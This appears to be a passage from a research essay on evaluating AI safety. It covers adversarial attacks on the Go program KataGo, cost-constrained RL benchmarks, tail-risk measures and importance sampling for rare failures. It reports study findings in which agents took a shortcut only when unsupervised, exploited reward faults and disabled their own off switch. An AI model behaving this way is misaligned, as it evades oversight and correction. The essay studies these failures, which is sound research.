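The results also show that a single strength rating can wrongly predict who wins. Rating systems such as Elo, which is used in chess, give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Since KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker, any such system would rate the attacker far below KataGo and predict that it almost never wins, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

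Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One counterexample is enough to show that a system that is strong on average is not necessarily dependable, but it cannot show how common such weaknesses are in other systems.

### Whether a real opponent would find the weakness

Many agents will have to handle conditions such as wind and wet floors, but will never face an opponent that searches for their weak points. The ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, plus unlimited queries to KataGo's network. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. It was therefore unlikely to matter to someone who wanted a strong practice partner.

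But the attack was easy to use once found. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. An attacker can therefore find a weakness by studying a freely available program and exploit it in programs that aren't freely available.

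Later versions of KataGo are harder for people to exploit, though an expert could still do it. The website *Adversarial policies in Go*, which has game records from this research, includes Pelrine's win over the December 2023 version when it used one visit per move. According to the site, the technique is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

The worst case therefore deserves more weight when someone stands to gain from a failure. Few people would profit from a warehouse cart that drives in circles, but a trading program's losses are someone else's profit, and rivals can watch how it responds and try again. A weakness can also come up by chance without an opponent, but then its frequency matters, and a trained attacker's win rate does not measure that.

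### A ceiling without a floor

Surviving one attack does not establish a minimum level of robustness, because it gives almost no evidence about how an agent will fare against other attackers. With a protective rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against one attacker, so one can be 95% confident that this attacker would win fewer than 0.3% of further games. The next attacker won 95.7% of games against the same protected version at 4,096 visits.

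Tseng and colleagues define a measure that makes the reason clear. An agent's training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation that could produce a successful attacker:

R(π) = min over training methods t of { C(t) : the attacker from t beats π at least half the time }

C(t) is the computation that method t uses. Because R is a minimum over every possible method, a successful attack shows that R is at most the computation that attack used. A failed attack rules out only that attack, since another method might succeed with less computation.

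For example, the defender from the nine-round arms race took about 28,300 GPU-days to train, including the training of the attackers it learned from. A copy of the defender would win half its games against it, so R could be no higher than that. One new attacker then won 91% of its games against the defender at 512 visits, after 2,434 GPU-days of training, and another won 81% after 1,401 GPU-days. Both results lowered the upper bound on R, but the experiment did not establish a lower bound.

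At 4,096 visits, the last attacker from the arms race won 59% of its games, while the attacker that had trained for 1,401 days won only 4% and had stopped improving with further training. A team that had tried only the weaker attacker might have concluded that the defender was safe with that much search.

A guaranteed minimum score would require an argument that covers every opponent in a stated set. For some small games, researchers can calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would gain, but Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for an exact calculation. Formal verification can similarly check a small navigation network against a specific rule, as in the robot experiments of Amir and colleagues.

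## What safety benchmarks measure

Judging an agent's safety by its score assumes that the score covers the harms that matter. The return includes only what the designer put into the reward, so most safety benchmarks add a second signal, called the cost, for unsafe events. The meaning of a good result depends on which events the cost includes and how the benchmark summarises the cost over many episodes.

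### Maximising reward within a cost budget

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary reinforcement learning task, plus a cost cₜ of zero or more at each step and a budget d. The cost of an episode is the sum

C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

and the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, and J_C is the expected value of C. In a typical benchmark task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step that breaks a rule adds 1 to C, and J_C must not exceed 25. An agent can therefore break a rule on an average of 2.5% of its steps and still meet the limit.

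A common way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on cost and trains the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never below zero. Suppose the budget is 25 and an agent can take a short route with a return of 30 and a cost of 60, or a detour with a return of 22 and a cost of 20. The formula gives 30 − 35λ for the short route and 22 + 5λ for the detour. The short route scores higher at first, but its cost is over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.2, the detour scores higher.

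The penalty depends only on the average cost, so two policies with the same average get the same penalty, even if one spreads its violations evenly across episodes and the other concentrates them in a few.

### Limits on the average, the tail and every step

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The result would be different under other kinds of limit.

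- A limit on the tail, CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ d, applies the budget to the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.
- A limit on the probability of violation, P(C > d) ≤ δ, restricts how often an episode may go over budget but not by how much.
- A limit on every step, cₜ ≤ w, ignores the total. If the cost were the force of a collision, one hard blow might fit within an episode's budget but break this limit.
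- The strictest limit is that no episode may ever have any cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for it wherever a violation would be a catastrophe, since there is then no acceptable amount. They consider an average budget suitable for things like battery use or wear.

The table compares Tetteh and Fleming's example with two invented policies, each over 100 episodes.

| | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Episodes within a budget of 25 | Episodes with no cost |
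|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 episodes at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| All 100 episodes at 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 99 episodes at 0, 1 at 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 99% | 99% |

The policy in the second row has the highest mean and the best tail, but it has at least one violation in every episode. CVaR is the same in the first and third rows, so it does not distinguish ten bad episodes from one disastrous one.

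A budget for mean episode cost limits the tail only loosely. Because costs cannot be negative, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) can be at most ten times the overall mean. A budget of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250.

### A safety score that the agent cannot see

Both the budget and the cost signal work only if the designer has noticed the harm and written it down. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, to study what happens when the designer has not done so. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want, including safety.

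The worlds are grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, usually loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. In one world, a box blocks the way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an agent that pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. An agent that takes two more steps and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both. Training on the reward therefore favours the irreversible route by two points, even though its hidden score, which reflects what the designers want, is eight points lower.

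Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C on all the worlds. Both algorithms learned to earn high rewards in these four worlds, but their hidden scores were poor.

| World | What the reward counts | What the hidden score counts | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus a penalty for a box that nobody can move back | To ignore where the box ended up |
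| Absent supervisor | The same, minus 30 for a shortcut if a supervisor is present | The same, minus 30 for the shortcut in every case | To take the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Boat race | 3 points for each arrow tile entered in the right direction | Progress around the track | To go back and forth |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that have water | To stand in a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |

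Another world has a tile with a 50% chance of halting the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button that disables this off switch. Pressing the button takes four extra steps and guarantees a reward of 38. If the agent doesn't press it, the reward is 42 when the tile lets it pass and −100 when the tile halts it, an average of −29. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, as theory predicts for algorithms of its type, but this required a small change to how it recorded interrupted actions.

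Leike and colleagues used 20 seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs from these results because A2C sometimes collapsed. The table above therefore shows what the agents do when training succeeds, but not how often it succeeds, which is also a safety question.

A model can get a good hidden score by accident. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the same worlds. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of about 41, close to the maximum, which counts as accepting interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. A model that made the same mistake about the button would have scored as unsafe.

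### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) replaced grids with simulated robots that move continuously, and the hidden score with a cost that the agent observes. It had three robots and three tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and has become the usual test for algorithms that train under a limit on cost.

In the benchmark's navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to them, press the right buttons or drive in circles. Several kinds of object in these tasks can trigger a cost. In the velocity tasks, a simulated body such as HalfCheetah or Hopper earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast.

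- Hazards are marked areas of the floor, and the robot pays for being inside one.
- Pillars are large fixed obstacles, and contact costs.
- Vases are fragile objects that the robot must not touch or move.
- Gremlins are objects that move around by themselves.

With the usual cost limit of 25, Ji and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with eight algorithms that take cost into account. On the velocity tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. They report that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on these tasks. This is true of the average across tasks, which hides some failures on individual tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit over six velocity tasks but was 2.38 times the limit on Humanoid.

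The navigation tasks were harder. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget on 14 of 20, but on six of those 14 it complied largely by not doing the task, and it earned less than a tenth of ordinary PPO's reward.

The choice of implementation affects cost as well as reward. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which tries to keep every policy update within the cost limit instead of adjusting a penalty on cost. On PointGoal1, a task where a simple robot drives to goals past hazards, the three implementations had costs of 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit.

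### The worst tenth of episodes

Safety-Gymnasium results normally give the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming retested five standard algorithms on three of its navigation tasks to see what the mean leaves out. They trained the agents, let each final policy play 100 episodes with new layouts, and sorted the episode costs from lowest to highest, C₍₁₎ to C₍₁₀₀₎. Their estimate of the tail is the average of the ten highest:

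CVaR₀.₁ ≈ (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

They call a policy tail-safe if this figure is no higher than the budget of 25.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR as multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
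| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine results is tail-safe, but the paper's title fits only one of them, CPO on PointGoal1, which has a mean cost of 19, within budget, and a tail cost of 139. The other eight also exceeded the budget on average, so their mean cost was already enough to reject them.

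Two clearer cases come from a later experiment on PointPush1, where SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76, and one of Tetteh and Fleming's own methods had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. A tenth of 204 is about 20, the overall mean, so nearly all the cost in the second case fell in the worst ten episodes. Both policies had a return of about zero. These experiments show that an agent with a low mean cost can still have a bad tail, but the agents in these examples had barely learned the task and nobody would want to use them.

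The exact multiples are uncertain because each row is based on one to four training runs, and each run's tail estimate on only ten episodes. If one episode with a cost of 500 replaced a harmless one among those ten, the estimate would rise by 50, which is twice the budget. Sampling error of that size could change the order of the rows, but it would probably not bring a tail of 350 within the budget. The next section covers failures too rare to appear in 100 episodes.

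#### Tighter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget with four kinds of stricter method, in 38 runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

- In 13 runs, a network predicted where the agent could still avoid a violation. Some of these runs pursued reward only there and tried to reduce danger everywhere else.
- In 4 runs, the agent could see how much of its budget remained and got a penalty in place of reward once it had spent it.
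- In 12 runs, the price λ followed the ten most recent episodes and responded to the worst of them or to their spread.
- In 9 runs, a network predicted a range of possible future costs for each action, and training penalised the upper end of that range.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming tried two methods on PointButton1, and the CVaR there was between 200 and 420.

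An agent that gives up on its task can still run up such costs because the robot incurs a cost at every step it spends inside a hazard. If it drifts into one and stops there, it can use up its budget in 25 steps. In the worst navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming plotted, violations accumulated over long stretches. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the agent has to go, which makes it hard to penalise the danger without penalising the task. They did not test this explanation, and each of their 38 runs used a different configuration with a single seed.

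#### Success in locomotion

OQ-SAC, a method Tetteh and Fleming adapted, could control tail costs on the velocity tasks. It penalises the upper quarter of predicted costs and, while collecting data, shifts actions towards ones that might turn out well. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had an average tail cost of 597, while OQ-SAC had a tail cost of zero and a return of 2,868. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the fifth narrowly missed with a tail cost of 28.3.

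Neither of the method's two ideas was necessary on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The method remained tail-safe on every seed without the nudge, and also when it penalised the average cost instead of the upper quarter. Training with a lower budget was an even simpler remedy. In a test with one seed, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a budget of 10 instead of 25, and on Hopper with a budget of 5.

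The two families of task seem to differ in how often an episode can be both safe and successful. A running agent can obey a speed limit by slowing down, while a navigating robot has to find a way around each hazard. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those had high returns.

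Tetteh and Fleming tested this by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one seed and 100 episodes for each setting.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Tail costs generally rise as hazards are added, but the agent with two hazards is an exception, and one seed is not enough to tell whether that was bad luck. Its results also differ widely between two measures of safety. It stayed within budget more often than any other agent in the table, yet its CVaR was nearly three times as high as with one hazard. For the CVaR to reach 116.2, the six episodes that went over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177.

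### Eight tasks, seven methods and more seeds

Running enough seeds on Safety-Gymnasium takes a long time because it simulates its robots on CPUs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark that runs entirely on a GPU. On three shared tasks, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

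CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Four resemble those of Safety-Gymnasium. In the other four, a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, a walker must avoid stepping on marked patches, a six-legged spider must keep certain feet off the ground, and an arm must reach a target without crossing hazards. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO ten times each on every task and tested each final policy for 128 episodes. They counted a method as safe on a task if its mean cost was below 25, and named the safe method with the highest reward the winner.

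| Method | How it treats cost | Safe tasks, level 1 | Safe tasks, level 2 | Safe tasks, level 3 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price (Lagrangian) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price, with damping against overshoot | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
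| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent is over budget | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost of each update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

PPOLag is the safest method but wins only two tasks, while P3O wins the most tasks but exceeds the safety limit on more than a quarter of them.

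The percentages of safe tasks should be read alongside the underlying costs, because a strict threshold counts small and large violations the same way. At level 2, PPOPID was safe on 50% of tasks and PPOCost on 38%, but their violations differed much more in size. PPOPID's four failures had mean costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPOCost reached 333 on the block-pushing task. PPOLag failed only one of 24 tasks, with a cost of 25.3, which could easily be chance.

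Some of the successes are equally uninformative. At level 3 of the spider task, where only the two centre feet may touch the ground, five of the seven safe methods stayed within budget but earned a reward of 0.1 or less. At level 1, even ordinary PPO stayed within budget on the low-ceiling and marked-patch tasks, so a method can pass them without learning anything about safety.

#### How seeds and settings affected the comparison

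Tomilin and colleagues also trained every method 20 times on the level 1 tasks to see how the 95% confidence interval around the mean score shrinks as seeds are added. On average, its half-width fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and fell more slowly after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not.

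A setting unrelated to safety had a large effect on rewards that extra seeds would not have revealed. Tomilin and colleagues had clipped PPO's policy changes at 0.3, the default in the code they built on. When they lowered this limit to 0.1 on the level 1 block-pushing task, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Their costs stayed close to the budget, at 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9.

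FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, scored about 50 in the same experiment. It had been the best safe method on block-pushing in the main comparison, but that comparison mostly measured how well the default settings of ordinary PPO suited the task, rather than how well each method handled constraints. The sweep used only three seeds per setting, but the gap is large, and the scores of all three PPO-based methods moved in the same direction.

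### Harm during training and harm afterwards

The safety measurements so far were taken after training, but an agent can be safe by then and have done a great deal of damage while learning. In one of the gridworlds, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island without touching the water. Rainbow and A2C both solved it, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first. The agents could observe their distance from the water at every step, but neither algorithm could use this information as a constraint.

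Tomilin and colleagues measure this kind of harm by the average amount by which an agent exceeds its budget over the whole of training, as a fraction of the budget:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d

C(t) is the mean episode cost after t steps of training. Suppose an agent's mean episode cost is 75 in the first half of training and 20 in the second. For half of training it exceeds the budget of 25 by 50, which is twice the budget, so its cumulative violation is 1, even though its final cost is within the budget. Staying 5 below the budget in the second half does not reduce the violation.

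By this measure, P3O was the worst of the four methods compared on seven of the eight level 1 tasks, though it also learned fastest on average. On the humanoid speed-limit task, it exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average during training but finished within it. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the budget on that task during training. Damping the penalty weight helped, since PPOPID exceeded the budget by less than PPOLag on every task where either did.

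Whether P3O's excess cost during training matters depends on where the training happens. Wagner and colleagues judge only the finished policy, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. The excess is harmless under that assumption, but it could rule P3O out for a robot that learns in a real warehouse. The humanoid experiment ran for 500 million steps in episodes of at most 2,000 steps, which makes at least 250,000 episodes. At an average excess of 25 per episode, the total is more than six million units of cost over the budget.

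### Counting the episodes without a violation

Wagner and colleagues trained 11 methods, including their own SB-TRPO, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of zero. They reported two measures that fit the aim of never violating a safety constraint. Safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table shows results for six of the methods, with five seeds each, on the hardest version of a task in which a simple robot drives to goals.

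| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | −2.2 |

CUP has the highest reward, FOCOPS has the highest safe reward, and C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, has the highest safety probability. SB-TRPO is the only one of the six with both a positive safe reward and a safety probability above 50%. Its mean cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, although nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation.

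Each of the new measures has a limitation. Safety probability doesn't distinguish an episode with one step inside a hazard from an episode with many. SB-TRPO's mean cost divided by its share of episodes with violations is about 56, so its violations were not brief, but its safety probability would be the same if they had been. Safe reward counts an episode with a violation as exactly zero, which can favor violations when returns are negative. CPO's average return is below zero, so it could improve its safe reward by entering a hazard in every episode.

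A budget of zero also puts some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier that penalizes cost then never falls, because the average cost cannot be below zero. Wagner and colleagues repeated the comparison with a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the older methods became much less safe without earning much more reward, so the zero budget was not what had kept their scores down there. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe.

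### What one unit of cost stands for

All these measures add up units of cost, and how meaningful a unit is depends on the rule that assigns it. A hazard in Safety-Gymnasium is a patch of floor that the robot can drive across undamaged. In CRAX, the spider incurs cost when it puts a foot down. These rules usefully test whether an agent can follow a restriction that conflicts with its reward, but breaking them would not hurt anyone.

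Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limits from the speed that an unconstrained agent reached with the same body. The humanoid may therefore move at up to 1.41 metres per second at the first level, an ordinary walking pace, and at half that speed at the third. A safety engineer would start from the speed at which a collision injures someone. The limits make sense for a benchmark because they ensure that reward and cost conflict, but a low cost on this task does not mean that the robot moves at a safe speed.

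The budget is just as arbitrary. CRAX sets it at 25 for every task, although episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each step in violation uses one unit of the budget, the agent may break the rule in 12.5% of steps in the shortest task and 1.25% in the longest. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover the constraints that matter when people and machines work together, and that its results may not transfer to complex real applications.

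A warehouse owner would therefore have to define a new cost function before using any of these methods, because they limit only what that function counts. Assigning one unit per collision would count a brushed sleeve the same as a broken leg. Weighting collisions by force would fix that but would still miss a cart that blocks a fire exit.

### Why test on such simple tasks

Leike and colleagues defend simple environments on two grounds. In a small grid, researchers can usually tell why an agent misbehaves because there are few possible causes. The grid also serves as a minimal check, because an algorithm that is unsafe in a world of a hundred cells is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. But they acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem and cannot prove there is none, and they want interpretability and formal verification to supplement it.

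One objection is that the test is unfair because nothing tells the agent in the box world that the corner matters, so its failure may show only that the designers withheld information. Leike and colleagues accept that the failures were to be expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding them. They reply that designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward, and that an agent should follow the intention behind its instructions. They also distinguish this problem from a lack of robustness. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so training pushes it to improve. Training gives no such push when the agent gains reward from a fault in the reward function, and better training makes it better at exploiting the fault.

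The objection limits what the minimal check can establish. A2C and Rainbow might behave well in the box world if the reward included the penalty for the corner, so their failure is little evidence of how they would behave with a complete reward. Benchmarks that give the agent a visible cost for unsafe behavior avoid this problem. Yet the tested methods still failed to control the tail of the cost distribution in crowded navigation tasks, even though the robot was simple and the cost registered every violation. A real warehouse would be no easier, since it would add poor sensors, unpredictable people and harms missing from the cost.

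## How much testing rare failures require

A benchmark may count every harm that matters and still miss one too rare to occur during the test. The sixth premise was that the testers ran enough episodes to reveal such failures. Measures of the worst episodes, such as CVaR, cannot reveal them either, because they average only episodes that occurred in the test.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, count each episode as either a catastrophic failure or not, and define an agent's failure probability as

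p = E[c(X, Z)]

X is the starting condition, such as the shape of a road, and is drawn from a stated distribution. Z is all the other randomness in the agent and its environment. The function c is 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so p is the long-run share of episodes that fail. p depends on the distribution of X as well as on the agent.

### What a test without failures shows

If n episodes are independent, the chance that an agent gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p:

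(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. An agent with a failure probability above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that p is below the limit. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A thousand episodes without a failure give a limit of 0.3%. If one of the n episodes fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, to about 6.3/n.

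Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the effect, and the same question applies to tests of agents. If the monitoring software detects only half of all failures, n episodes without a recorded failure give an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

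An agent has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. Suppose a team wants to show that its cart fails less than once in 1,000 episodes, and therefore requires 3,000 episodes without a failure. A cart that fails once in 3,000 episodes on average is within the limit, but would pass the test only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 episodes.

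The amount of testing required becomes impractical when failures are as rare as fatal road accidents. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show that autonomous vehicles are safe enough. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of episodes.

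### An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues showed that the problem already arises in ordinary simulated tasks. In one task, an agent drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. They tested five agents on each task. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after roughly 275,000 training episodes.

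A test of 1,000 random episodes would miss this fault 99% of the time. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, which is correct but 330 times the true rate. For a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, the testers would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent needed to learn the task.

#### Learning from earlier versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. The final agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions, which fell more often and whose falls were already in the training records.

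1. Take the records from training, leaving out the beginning, when the agent fails all the time.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 standing poses) and select the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
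4. Run the final agent from there, and repeat the third step until it fails.

The predictor does not need to estimate the final agent's failure rate accurately. If it overestimates every failure probability tenfold, it still ranks the starting conditions in the same order and so selects the same ones.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random, median agent | 1,000 | 110,000 |
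| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor, median agent | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Range of savings over five agents | 65 to 250 times | 2,100 to 3,800 times |
| Time to find a failure at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including training it | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The savings in time are smaller, at 27 and 61 times, mainly because training the predictor takes longer than the search itself.

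### Importance sampling

A tester who finds a fall after 33 episodes cannot conclude that the agent falls once in 33 episodes, because the predictor selected unusually difficult poses. Importance sampling corrects for such a selection. The tester draws starting conditions from a new distribution q, which favours difficult ones, and gives each failure a weight:

estimate of p = (1/n) Σ W(Xₜ) c(Xₜ, Zₜ), where W(x) = p_X(x)/q(x)

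Here p_X(x) is how often starting condition x occurs in the stated distribution, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. If a condition is 500 times as common in the test as in the stated distribution, each failure from it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal p on average over many repetitions of the test. Let f(x) be the chance of failure from condition x. The average of each weighted outcome is

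Σ q(x) × [p_X(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p_X(x) f(x) = p

The q(x) cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on which conditions the tester favours. q(x) only has to be above zero for every condition that occurs in the stated distribution and can lead to failure.

The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies from test to test. Uesato and colleagues proved that it varies least when q(x) is proportional to p_X(x)√f(x). Since f is unknown, they used the predictor's estimate of it. They drew a condition at random and accepted it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, so a condition with a 1% predicted chance of failure had a 10% chance of being accepted.

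#### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse cart has two kinds of starting condition, and its owner tests both kinds equally often.

| | Ordinary start | Difficult start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes in use | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of failure | 0 | 10% |
| Share of episodes in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure | 1.998 | 0.002 |

The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 episodes would include about one difficult start and would have a 90% chance of showing no failure. The weighted test would include about 500 difficult starts and 50 failures. Its estimate would be 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Random testing would need about 526,000 episodes to be as precise.

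#### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

The savings in Uesato and colleagues' experiments were much smaller for measuring the failure rate than for finding a failure. They counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate. Random testing needed 11,000 episodes in driving and 510,000 for the humanoid to get a good estimate 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000, or 14 and 34 times fewer.

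Estimating a failure rate can take far more episodes than finding one failure, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. A search can stop at the first failure, even if it keeps trying one kind of difficult pose. For the humanoid, finding a fall took only 33 episodes, but the guided estimate of the failure rate still took 15,000.

### What can make the failure rate wrong

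#### New kinds of failure

The predictor learns from weaker versions of the agent, so it may miss a kind of failure that only the final version has. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. This found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent still fell from other poses. In driving, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures had happened on tracks from the test distribution, and none of those tracks made the final agents crash. The agents had learned to handle those conditions but still failed under others. The predictor found failures in all ten agents, which suggests that it had learned what makes a starting condition difficult.

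Suppose the predictor in the cart example overlooks that ordinary starts also lead to failure once in 10,000 episodes, which doubles the true rate to about two in 10,000. The 500 or so ordinary starts in the test have a 95% chance of producing no failures, in which case the estimate stays at about one in 10,000. In most of the other tests, a single ordinary failure with a weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The average over many tests is correct, but a team that runs the test once will probably report about half the true rate.

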